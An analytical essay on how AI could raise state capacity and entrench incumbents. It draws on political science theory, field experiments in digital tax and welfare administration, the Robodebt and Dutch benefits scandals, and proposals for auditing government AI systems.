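# AI, State Capacity and the Entrenchment of Incumbent Power

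## State capacity, accountability and entrenched power

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, for example to tax, deliver benefits and enforce law. Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise it because so much government work consists of handling information, such as matching records, checking claims and answering letters. A tax office that can compare every return with bank data collects more of what people owe. It can also search an opposition newspaper's accounts for something to prosecute. Political scientists were studying the relation between state capacity and accountability long before AI, and most of their concepts apply to it.

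The incumbent is the person, party or ruling group that currently controls the government. The state is distinct from the incumbent. A tax office normally continues to operate after the party in charge of it leaves power, and that party's opponents can gain control of the whole state apparatus by winning an election. A problem arises when the incumbent can use that apparatus to make such a handover less likely.

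### Infrastructural and despotic power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two meanings of state power. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any subject, but had trouble reaching one who was out of sight. Western governments are closer to the reverse. They tax wages at source, hold extensive information about everyone and can enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day, but people would call it a coup if a president had a rival killed or seized the rival's property. Combining the two kinds of power gives four ideal types, shown here with Mann's examples.

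| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union come near it |

Mann argues that infrastructural power has grown over the very long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend. This is mildly reassuring about AI, since earlier gains in state reach from literacy, coinage and the telegraph did not reliably bring despotism. But Mann added that greater reach means more binding rules, which make despotic power over individuals and marginal or minority groups more likely, even where the state remains weak against powerful interests.

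Researchers who measure state capacity mostly leave despotic power out. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), define capacity by a few core functions: protecting against external threats, maintaining internal order, providing the basic infrastructure of economic life, and raising revenue. They argue that what a state can do is separate from who decides what it should do. They distinguish extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (using force) and administrative capacity (running policies and services), and find the three strongly interrelated in annual estimates from 1960 to 2015. For example, taxing people requires records of who they are and where they live, which the police can also use. A correlation across countries does not show that any particular benefits database will end up with the police, but it suggests that a government will find it hard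 to improve its administration without also strengthening its coercive ability.

### The narrow corridor

Economist Daron Acemoglu and political scientist James Robinson call the conditions under which liberty survives the "narrow corridor". In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* (2019), Acemoglu explained that a society too weak to resist its state ends up with despotism, while one that is too strong ends up with a state that cannot protect its citizens. People without a state are not free either, because their communities tend to keep the peace through restrictive customs, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms". Liberty depends on state and society pushing each other to grow stronger, a race they call the Red Queen effect after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass*.

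In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) turned this into a formal model. Elites control the state and invest in its capacity, while society invests in its own capacity to organise and act together. Both investments are productive, and each also improves that side's chances in a contest over who sets policy. The key assumption is that capacity costs more to build below a certain threshold than above it. To collect an excise tax, for example, a state must first train collectors, post them around the country, and pay and supervise them. Once they are in place, adding another tax costs less.

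The long-run outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting balance between the elite and society. If the elite begins well ahead, the result is a despotic state, as in Prussia. If society begins well ahead, hardly any state develops, as in Montenegro. If they start even, as in Switzerland, the result is what Acemoglu and Robinson call an inclusive state. This type ends up with the most state capacity, because an elite that already dominates has less reason to keep building it. Mann had noticed something similar about the Second World War, in which Britain mobilised its society more fully than either Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did.

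The most useful result for AI is that, in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the same increase in state power can move a weak state into the corridor or push a balanced one out of it into despotism. They were not writing about AI, but if they are right, whether a given AI system is good or bad for liberty depends on the country that adopts it. Their evidence, three European histories chosen because the countries had much in common, illustrates the mechanism but can do little to test it.

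In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. They see AGI pushing societies out of the corridor on either side, towards a "despotic Leviathan" or an "absent Leviathan". Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.

The push towards despotism begins with cheaper surveillance. Software can watch every camera feed continuously, whereas officers used to look through recordings after somebody reported a crime. Governments can then strictly enforce rules that everyone had relied on them to enforce loosely. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. American regulators had the company recall it in 2022, though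 police officers rarely bother human drivers for doing the same. Inside government, AI also speeds the move to what scholars of administration call system-level bureaucracy, in which a central system makes the decisions and few officials handle individual cases. Unless somebody deliberately builds in other points of control, very few people end up directing the whole agency.

AI can also weaken the state, because people outside government have it too. They can use it to build financial structures that no inspector can follow, invent identities or organise in large numbers, and billions of software agents acting for their owners may produce more activity than a state can track. If private groups adopt the technology faster than governments do, the state loses legitimacy and the practical ability to govern. AI representatives that learn citizens' views might convey more of those views to government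 than voting does, or might give someone a new way to distort them.

Bullock and colleagues offer a framework and some plausible mechanisms but do not estimate which push is stronger. Both could also operate at once on different people. A government might track a welfare claimant's every transaction without knowing what a large company's systems are doing. That would be a sharper form of Mann's observation about strong and weak groups.

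### Who holds a government to account

Accountability is the ability of citizens and institutions to make rulers explain their actions and to sanction or remove them. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) classifies accountability by who constrains the government. Citizens exercise vertical accountability through elections and parties. Other state institutions, such as courts, legislatures, auditors and ombudsmen, exercise horizontal accountability. The media and civil society exercise diagonal accountability, which depends on the other two forms to produce sanctions. A journalist, for example, can publish proof of a bribe but cannot convict anyone.

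These forms of accountability usually rise and fall together. Across 177 countries and territories from 1900 to 2016, Lührmann and colleagues find a correlation of 0.72 between their vertical and horizontal indices, which are based on expert assessments. But there are large exceptions. In 2016, Iran scored low overall but had comparatively strong oversight bodies, while Bangladesh had weak oversight bodies but an active civil society. In South Africa, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984, a decade before the elections that ended apartheid.

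The distinction matters for AI because voters and auditors can check different things. Voters judge a government's whole record once every few years. Elections are therefore poorly suited to finding out whether a risk-scoring model treats one district unfairly, or whether a minister's staff have been searching a police database for information on rivals. Detecting and ending such abuses requires someone with the right to see the logs and the power to stop the practice. A country can have clean elections without anyone in that position, and horizontal accountability takes longer to develop after a political transition than the other forms do.

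Some evidence suggests that established democracies have this problem too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems from conception to use, including a licence-plate recognition network in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The researchers found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. These features included administrative data diverted to law enforcement and political punishment, gaps in regulation, and operators who ignored the procedures meant to keep a human in charge. The researchers had expected the features to differ markedly between types of regime. Executives, especially in security and military institutions, often ran centralised systems without formal oversight. Fragmented systems escaped oversight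 by spreading responsibility across so many parties that none was accountable. Six systems, chosen partly because public documents about them exist, cannot show how common these problems are.

### Popularity, entrenchment and lock-in

A party may stay in office for twenty years just because it governs well: benefits arrive on time, the roads are safe, and voters see no reason to change. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, do not count this as entrenchment, because a system that keeps responding to preferences that happen not to change is a democracy working well. If AI makes services better and the incumbent wins votes for it, the incumbent has earned those votes. Contestability, meaning that rivals have a real chance to oppose, check and replace those in power, remains intact because the same voters can switch to another party when services get worse.

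Entrenchment is a fall in the chance that an incumbent loses power, beyond what good performance would earn. If a government with a middling record would lose half its elections on fair terms, but loses only one in five because it controls the police and the broadcasters, the difference is entrenchment. Changing the formal rules, such as by redrawing electoral districts, is the familiar method, but Levinson and Sachs show that ordinary policy can also entrench incumbents. In 2011, without changing anyone's right to vote, Wisconsin's Republican-dominated legislature sharply restricted the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which generally supported Democrats, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Most of the advantages AI could give an incumbent likewise need no change to election law, so they may not trigger its safeguards.

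The boundary is hard to draw, and Levinson and Sachs doubt that it can be drawn cleanly. They take voters' preferences as given, however those preferences were formed. On that approach, a government that stayed popular through an enormous campaign of personalised AI persuasion would not be entrenched. Measuring entrenchment against the government's performance would catch that case, but it requires a difficult judgement about how much support the government's record alone would have won. Not all entrenchment is objectionable. Constitutions entrench rights and elections on purpose, and most protections for an opposition work only because the government of the day cannot easily repeal them.

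Lock-in is entrenchment so strong that the chance of losing power stays near zero for a very long time. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe an order that others can no longer meaningfully contest or reverse. They think AI could produce such an order mainly because rulers have always needed other people, and obedient AI could do much of what those people do. Heads of state rely on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and on a population whose work and military service give it some leverage. Lower-level officials also have room to question, delay, refuse or expose orders, which scholars call bureaucratic autonomy. Some writers argue that a government freed from such dependence could last almost indefinitely. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could lead to this kind of order but do not estimate how likely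 any of the routes is.

An entrenched incumbent can still lose power after a bad enough recession or a split among its allies. But it controls many of the institutions that would have to undo its advantage, so a modest lead may grow. Under lock-in, correction is no longer possible, and the population has to live with the government's mistakes as well as its preferences.

### When the state is too weak

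A less capable state is not necessarily a safer one. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that large technology companies already set norms of public communication, run essential digital infrastructure and make decisions about people's access to jobs, credit and public services, largely without a democratic mandate. A regulator may order such a company to be transparent and still lack the staff and tools to tell whether it has complied. Stead and Hobbs report that three of these companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

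Mann's history helps to explain why AI could favour either side. The state never had sole use of the techniques that extended its reach. Merchants, for example, also used literacy and coinage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the more extreme possibility that a non-state actor could build an automated military force from scratch.

Private power of this kind is a competing danger. Voters gain little from replacing a government if the new one cannot enforce the law against a company or a militia, and they have no vote on who runs either. The remedies for the two dangers conflict. Denying a government AI tools limits what an incumbent can do with them, but it also leaves regulators and tax inspectors further behind the firms they supervise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentrated nor diffuse access to AI as automatically safe, and says the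 consequences depend on accountability, institutional constraints and whether people can contest decisions.

### What AI can do for a government at the end of 2026

AI systems can now read and draft documents in bulk, translate and transcribe, recognise faces and number plates, pick unusual cases out of millions of records, and write software. As agents, which plan and carry out tasks with many steps, they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. They also make mistakes, and sometimes present them with great confidence. Governments can use them across all of Hanson and Sigman's dimensions of state capacity, from tax audits to street cameras to benefit claims. Rulers who govern by fear may also hope that prediction will ease the dictator's dilemma, in which fear makes people hide their views and leaves the ruler unsure who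 is loyal.

Government use of AI has tended to lag behind the technology. The US federal government began an inventory of its AI uses in 2023 and collected more than 1,000. Bullock and colleagues found mostly tools that produced data, simplified it or supported a human decision, and no agents doing varied and complex work on their own. Agents can now do a good deal of such work, so old databases, procurement, staff skills and public trust are probably bigger remaining obstacles than the software.

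Each of these abilities can be used for opposing purposes. A model that finds suspicious invoices is as useful to an auditor investigating a minister as to a minister looking for something to hold over an opponent. Assessing each ability therefore requires establishing who can use it, against whom, and who can check that use.

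## Delivering services and collecting taxes

Paying a pension and sending a tax bill involve much the same work. An office has to identify the person, gather what the government already knows about them, decide how much is due, move the money, and check afterwards for mistakes and fraud. E-government, the delivery and management of public services through digital systems, can speed up each of these steps.

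Identification comes first because an official can easily add an invented name to a paper list and pocket the payments. A fingerprint or a national identity number makes this harder. If the same number appears in payroll, bank and property records, the benefits or tax office can link those records and rely less on what the person declares. A clerk, a fixed rule or a statistical model then turns the linked records into a decision. The office pays into an account or delivers a bill, and auditors later compare some of the payments or tax returns with what actually happened. Early errors carry through the later steps, so if the office matches a claimant with somebody else's earnings, it will collect a debt the claimant does not owe.

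The best measurements of what such systems achieve come from field experiments, done before modern AI, with fingerprint readers, payment software, online forms and digital maps. These results still matter because governments are adding AI to systems of this kind, and because much of the trouble came from officials and taxpayers who stood to lose from the new technology.

### Wages for rural workers in India

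India's rural employment guarantee entitles every rural household to 100 days of paid manual work a year. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, officials called Field Assistants recorded who had worked, and often held the workers' post-office passbooks. If a worker had earned 100 rupees, the Field Assistant might claim 150 from the state and hand over 90, keeping 60.

In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) tested a payment system designed to stop this. They and the state government randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, with some 19 million people, received biometric smartcards. The first 112 subdistricts got them about two years before the other 45. Workers collected their wages in the village from a local woman hired to pay them. Her card reader scanned one of the worker's ten fingers, chosen at random, and authorised the payment if the scan matched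 the card.

After two years, only about half of all payments in the first group used the cards, but workers were already getting their money 6 to 10 days sooner and spending 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Household earnings from the scheme rose by 24% while government spending on it did not change, so the extra money must have come from what officials had been taking. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that leakage, the share of funds lost on the way to workers, fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%. This reduction was worth about $38.5 million a year, while the system cost $4 million to set up and run.

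Fingerprints were responsible for only part of this. Payments sped up wherever the new paying agents took over, whether or not a worker had a card, but theft fell only among workers who had one. This comparison was not itself randomised. The government also let people without cards collect their wages under the old paper-based checks. This left room for fraud, but nobody lost wages because of a missing card or a worn fingerprint, and the researchers found no sign that poor or vulnerable people were worse off. Andhra Pradesh was also unusually well equipped to run the project. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* notes that the state had more administrative capacity than many of its peers and put a good deal of political capital into the project.

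*E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2022) examines a different step of the same employment scheme, the release of money to villages, in Bihar, a poorer state. Under the old system, each village council received an advance. When it ran out, the council asked the block office (the next tier up) for more, and the block office passed the request to the district, which authorised the transfer. This took three months on average, and nobody had to list the workers until later. Under the new system, a village official entered the workers' names and wages in a database, and the money arrived automatically. An auditor could check the names while people still remembered whether they had worked.

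Removing district and block officials from the process could have increased theft, because village officials would no longer have had to share the proceeds with them. The experiment covered 195 blocks with 33 million people and ran from September 2012 to March 2013. Spending fell by 24%, while an independent household survey found no drop in work or wages. When the researchers matched the scheme's records against a census, they found 5% fewer apparently nonexistent single-worker households. The median declared wealth of the scheme's officials was 14% lower than in the comparison areas.

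Workers gained much less from this than they had in Andhra Pradesh. The savings went to the state budget. Wages arrived later than before because village officials had to enter the data first, and many had to travel to the block office to do it.

The state abandoned the reform after seven months under intense pressure from the scheme's own officials. The only figures available at that point showed spending falling and delays rising, as they would if the programme were collapsing. The household survey later showed that the drop in spending was money that had previously been stolen. In 2015, partly because of the full results, the national ministry won approval for a similar reform across India, and Banerjee and colleagues found that it cut labour spending by 19%, an effect that lasted for several years. One of them, Santhosh Mathew, had helped to design the Bihar reform as the state's senior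 rural development official, but evidence from several independent sources points the same way.

### Tax forms and tax bills

In Tajikistan, small firms used to queue at the tax office every month to hand in paper forms, usually to the same official. Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, studied 1,498 firms in the capital, Dushanbe. They trained a randomly chosen group to file online and helped them register. As a result, 93% of that group filed online, compared with 60% of the comparison group. They used this difference to estimate the effect of filing online.

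Firms saved almost five hours a month, about 40% of the time they spent on taxes. Total revenue did not change measurably, but tax payments doubled among firms that the tax authority rated as more likely to evade. Among the other firms, tax payments seem to have fallen, and so did bribes. Okunogbe and Pouliquen conclude, partly from interviews, that officials had been helping the first group to pay less. They are less sure why payments fell in the second. Officials may have been making honest firms pay too much in order to meet revenue targets, or they may have known enough about these firms to stop them from cheating, a check that was lost when the visits ended.

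The gain in revenue from the riskier firms then faded. Online filing was voluntary, and within six months 22% of the riskier firms had gone back to paper, compared with 9% of the rest. If a government lets people avoid a digital check, the worst offenders will probably be the first to do so. Making the check compulsory solves that problem, but then people whom the system treats wrongly can't opt out either.

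Local governments in Ghana had the more basic problem that they could not find the taxpayers. Only about a quarter of properties had an official address, and one property tax bill gave the location only as opposite a certain school. In the average district, officials delivered 43% of the bills, and collectors' salaries came to 64% of what they collected. In *Technology and Tax Capacity*, Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in Madina, a municipality near Accra. They assigned 56 collectors about 135 bills each and gave half of the collectors a tablet with a digital map of the properties.

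After six weeks, the collectors with tablets had delivered 27% more bills and collected 103% more revenue than those without. Better navigation alone could not explain the difference in revenue. Dzansi and colleagues argue that collectors who spent less time lost had more time to learn which households were able and willing to pay, and concentrated on those. Richer households paid a larger share of what they owed, while the poorest quarter paid no more tax than before. But reports of bribery also rose, mainly among poorer households, some of which may have paid the collector to leave without delivering a bill. The tablets did not record what happened at the door. The experiment was small, though an earlier pilot in the same place had given similar results.

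### AI in the tax office and the civil service

AI most directly affects deciding cases and finding errors, the steps that these systems left to people. *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021) reports that the Bulgarian tax agency's rules marked 15,000 tax returns a month as high-risk. Further criteria cut these to 500, and audits then found about 100 taxpayers involved in fraud. About four in five audits therefore found no fraud, and the agency did not closely examine the other 14,500 returns. The paper's model, which uses data on the whole population of taxpayers, found more of the suspicious firms in past data for the same number of false alarms.

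A model that finds more fraud in past data may not help a tax office collect more money. Tax evasion in India often involves bogus firms, which exist only on paper. ICTD's *Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data* explains that these firms issue fake receipts, which real firms use to reduce their tax. Inspectors have to visit a firm's address to prove that nobody is there, and they do not have time for many visits. In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on several years of tax returns from one Indian state. They then had inspectors visit the firms it flagged, except for a random group left out for comparison.

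The model was accurate, and inspectors often found that the firms it flagged did not exist. Yet the inspections did not significantly increase the number of registrations the department cancelled or the tax it recovered. Barwahwala and colleagues attribute this to selection bias and to the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing systems. According to Bullock and colleagues, the department acted late and inconsistently even after an inspector had confirmed that a firm was fictitious, because it had no clear procedure for following up flags. A better model would not have helped much, but an AI agent that drafted the cancellation order and followed up with the responsible official might have, if the department had been willing to let it do so.

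Evidence on general office work is similarly mixed. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that drafts and summarises documents, for three months. Users estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, according to results the government published in June 2025. The Department for Business and Trade published an evaluation of its own pilot later that year and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Both pilots used the assistants of 2024, which mostly helped with small tasks such as writing a paragraph or a meeting note. Today's agents can carry out whole tasks, so these results probably understate what is now possible. Even so, saving staff time does not necessarily mean that a department processes more claims or collects more tax.

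### Eligible people cut off

A tighter check can also deny benefits to people who are entitled to them. In the state of Jharkhand, the government tied subsidised food rations to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and cancelled ration cards it believed belonged to "ghosts", beneficiaries who did not exist. The Wire reported that the economists who had studied the smartcards found in a sample survey that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

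The published version of *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) concludes that corruption fell but that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms. Critics dispute the finding on corruption, but they do not dispute that eligible people lost food. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and co-authors object that the researchers' public summaries gave the impression of experimental evidence that the fingerprint checks had reduced leakage, when the study contained none.

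The same technology did so much better in Andhra Pradesh than in Jharkhand largely because the two states treated failed matches differently. Andhra Pradesh still paid workers without a card by hand, while in Jharkhand a household without a link to Aadhaar could lose its card. A false positive, where the system treats a genuine claimant as a fraud, therefore meant a little paperwork in Andhra Pradesh and the loss of a family's rations in Jharkhand.

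Administrative records count a cancelled card as a saving whether it belonged to a nonexistent beneficiary or to a widow whose fingerprints were too worn to scan. Complaints are also an unreliable guide. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials with a stake in the old system tried to delay the smartcards by saying that they caused problems for beneficiaries, and officials in Bihar used the same argument. In Jharkhand, activists and journalists made a very similar complaint and were right. Someone had to ask households to find out which complaints were true.

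### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that did not use AI, demanded money back from people who had received welfare payments. Recipients reported their income to the welfare agency every fortnight, while the tax office held totals for longer periods. The scheme divided the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

This averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Spread over the whole year, that A$26,000 comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight they claimed benefits. People with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits, were therefore more likely than others to look dishonest.

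The person then had to explain the discrepancy, which could mean finding payslips from years before. The government claimed a debt from anyone who failed to provide enough information, and collected it from future benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

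Several institutions could have stopped this earlier. An administrative tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the government kept using it on everyone else. The government also had legal advice that the method was unlawful. The Ombudsman investigated, but a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later found that officials had behaved in ways "designed to mislead and impede" that investigation, as iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* reports. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. By then some victims had died, and the court later accepted that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

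The court case stopped the scheme but did not reveal how much officials had known. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million on top of the refunds. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that the claimants and their lawyers then lacked important evidence that the government later gave to the Royal Commission. That inquiry took place because a new government was elected. The prime minister's statement on the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* calls the inquiry a key election commitment of the new Labor government and strongly emphasizes the previous government's guilt. The new evidence allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, meaning deliberate or reckless abuse of official power, and in June 2026 the court replaced the old settlement with one that added A$475 million in compensation.

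The rivals who opened the files clearly had a partisan interest in doing so, and opening them helped the victims. If the same party had stayed in office, the refunds would probably have gone ahead, but the government might have kept much of the evidence to itself.

Undoing automated decisions also takes far longer than making them. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) discusses debts from income apportionment, a related method of assigning earnings to fortnights. Millions of these cases still needed review in July 2025, and a court had ruled that recipients must receive procedural fairness, which requires people to examine individual files. The government's budget listed the eventual cost as unquantifiable. About 159 people had been criminally prosecuted since 2018 over unlawful debts, and may have been convicted on defective evidence.

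### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and settles the amount later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the high-scoring ones. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

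A high score did not by itself create a debt, and the worst damage came from how the tax authority then treated parents. It read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who had missed a signature or failed to prove a small payment might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. It also denied many parents a payment plan because it had labelled them fraudsters. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often could not find out, and some who eventually got their files found pages of blacked-out text.

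In Australia, the courts ended the scheme once a suitable case reached them. But the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years. It reversed its position in October 2019 and allowed the tax authority to take the circumstances into account. By then, journalists and a few members of parliament, one of them from a governing party, had spent years extracting documents from the ministry. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the following month.

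The prime minister, Mark Rutte, nevertheless won the election in March 2021 and formed another government. Voters were also weighing the pandemic and other issues, and most of them had never received a letter from the benefits office. That left courts, auditors and legislators to correct the problem, and for a long time most of them failed to do so.

### Who gains politically

Better delivery can free people from local brokers. A Field Assistant who keeps a worker's passbook can take a cut of the wages and expect favours in return for work or prompt payment. He loses much of this power when someone else pays the wages after a fingerprint check. The Tajik firms that stopped visiting their tax official were in a similar position. For people who depended on a broker, this independence may matter as much as the extra income.

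Removing the broker shifts some of his power to the centre. In Bihar, the state government had first told districts to top up village accounts whenever the balance fell below 100,000 rupees. The districts ignored this, so the state took them out of the process. That was good for honest administration, but it also meant that a few people in the state capital now set the terms on which money reached every village. When people at the centre get a rule wrong, they can harm far more people than a dishonest clerk, who can cheat only those who come to his window. Robodebt's mistaken formula reached hundreds of thousands of Australians. Local officials also know things that a central database does not record, such as which ration card belongs to a real family. If a government takes away the discretion that lets them steal, they can no longer make sensible exceptions either.

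AI could push further in the same direction, but it need not. In Ghana, the tablets strengthened a municipality. The International Growth Centre's *The promise and pitfall of technology* quotes a Ghanaian politician, Hajia Mahama, saying in 2020 that the days of relying too heavily on central grants were over. When a local government raises its own revenue, the central government can't punish it as easily by withholding money, which matters if the opposition runs the local government.

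Incumbents also gain if voters reward them for better services. Muralidharan and colleagues note that politicians often neglect state capacity because they expect the benefits to arrive after they have left office, and prefer programmes that let them hand out favours. The smartcards produced benefits within two years, soon enough to help the government that introduced them. Votes won this way are not a sign of entrenchment unless the incumbent also uses the records to choose whom to canvass, merges them with police files, or quietly slows payments in opposition districts. None of the four field experiments measured how people voted, so they provide no direct evidence of the size of the electoral benefit.

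Governments claim credit for improvements in tax collection. In May 2025 Harpal Singh Cheema, the finance minister of the Indian state of Punjab, attributed the discovery of a large fake-billing fraud partly to 15 software modules developed with a technical institute. The Week's *Bogus billing scam of Rs 1,500 cr unearthed in Punjab* (2025) reports that he also compared revenue from the goods and services tax under his party, 627 billion rupees in three years, with 630 billion in five years under its predecessor. By those figures, average annual revenue rose by about two-thirds, but the comparison does not account for inflation, economic growth or the pandemic, which fell in the predecessor's term. Voters cannot tell from such figures how much the software contributed. To measure that, researchers would need a comparison group and access to tax records, and the government, which wants the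 credit, decides whether they get either.

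## Using AI to check the government

Like a tax office, the people who oversee a government hold, or could demand, far more records than they can read. An auditor samples a few contracts out of thousands, and a legislator's aide skims the summary of a 200-page rule. AI that can read all of this material could strengthen overseers as well as the government.

### The scrutable state

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" that he dates in the United States to 1887. That year Congress set up an expert commission to regulate the railroads, because judges and legislators could not keep up with questions such as what counted as a fair freight rate. The commission's staff had statistics and the telegraph, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the commission had got a rate right. Punch cards and computers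 later had similar effects, letting agencies take on harder problems but leaving courts, Congress and the public less able to follow the results. "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," Justice John Paul Stevens admitted while the Supreme Court was considering a technical air pollution case.

Courts compensated by checking procedure. A judge who cannot tell whether a pollution limit is correct can still check whether the agency kept a record, gave reasons and answered objections. Agencies responded by producing more documentation. A recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number. It drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble, although the law requires a "concise general statement".

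Caputo thinks government has lost scrutability, the ability of outsiders to understand why an agency made a decision and identify who was responsible. He thinks the Supreme Court has been trying to restore it by moving power to institutions that people can understand. In June 2026, for example, the court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. This approach makes government less expert. AI might avoid that loss of expertise by making complicated decisions easier to understand, so that agencies would not have to become simple.

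Someone refused a disability benefit today may get a form letter citing obscure criteria. An AI system with access to the case file could explain which medical evidence fell short and what would change the result, which would also help the claimant spot mistakes. A congressional aide could ask an AI system which assumptions lie behind an estimate of a rule's costs and benefits, and how the estimate changes if future harms are given more weight. When a decision is about values, such as how much privacy to give up for security, Caputo wants AI to set out the choice and leave it to people.

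Caputo argues that checking an answer usually takes less work than producing one, and that auditors can reuse a good test on many systems and cases. The work of oversight might then grow more slowly than the complexity of government. He accepts that if the two grow at the same rate, his scheme fails and becomes another layer of paperwork.

### A dossier for each system

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would state what the system does, whether a person really reviews its output, what data it uses and how often it is wrong, overall and for different groups. It would also include the results of attempts to make the system fail, a monitoring plan, a log of changes, the official responsible,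 and anything the vendor insists on keeping secret. The agency would have to preserve and disclose the dossier as part of the record that courts already review.

Suppose an agency uses a model trained on claims from before the pandemic to recommend which disability claims to refuse, and it refuses the claim of a woman with long COVID. Her lawyer could find in the dossier that the agency never tested the model on such cases. The judge would ask whether the agency had tested and monitored the model properly and whether independent auditors had confirmed this, which would not require understanding the model. If the answer to both questions was yes, the judge would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable, though the claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". If either answer was no, the judge would examine the decision more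 sceptically and could order the agency to correct the system.

Such an order would help everyone whose case the system handles, unlike the tribunal rulings against Australia's Robodebt scheme, which helped only those who appealed.

A legislature might find the change log more useful. An update can make a model refuse thousands more claims without anyone amending a rule. Caputo would require the agency to give notice and explain the expected effects whenever an update materially changes the outcomes, the reasoning or the people affected. A committee could then ask who approved the update and why refusals rose.

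Robodebt is also a good test of the proposal. Proper testing would have exposed the flaw in income averaging, but a rule limited to AI might not have covered such simple arithmetic. Officials who were prepared to obstruct the Ombudsman could have written a misleading dossier too.

Much therefore depends on who the auditors are. Caputo suggests units inside each agency, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and a central reviewer for the most important systems, perhaps in the White House budget office. Only the GAO works for Congress. A president with something to hide would have some influence over all the others, and probably more since the June ruling.

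### What audits did to Brazilian mayors

The best evidence that exposure restrains incumbents comes from human auditors. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each one, examining accounts, visiting building sites and hearing residents' complaints. In São Francisco do Conde, in Bahia, auditors found the municipality had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor, which had no construction experience, had paid another firm R$1.8 million to do the work and had given the mayor's family a flat. The federal comptroller's office sent its reports to prosecutors and local legislators, and published summaries.

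*Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, by Ferraz and Finan, compared municipalities that the lottery picked before the local elections of October 2004 with those it picked afterwards. Only voters in the first group could know the audit results when they voted. The comparison covered 373 municipalities whose mayors could run for a second term, and controlled for the number of corrupt practices the auditors had found.

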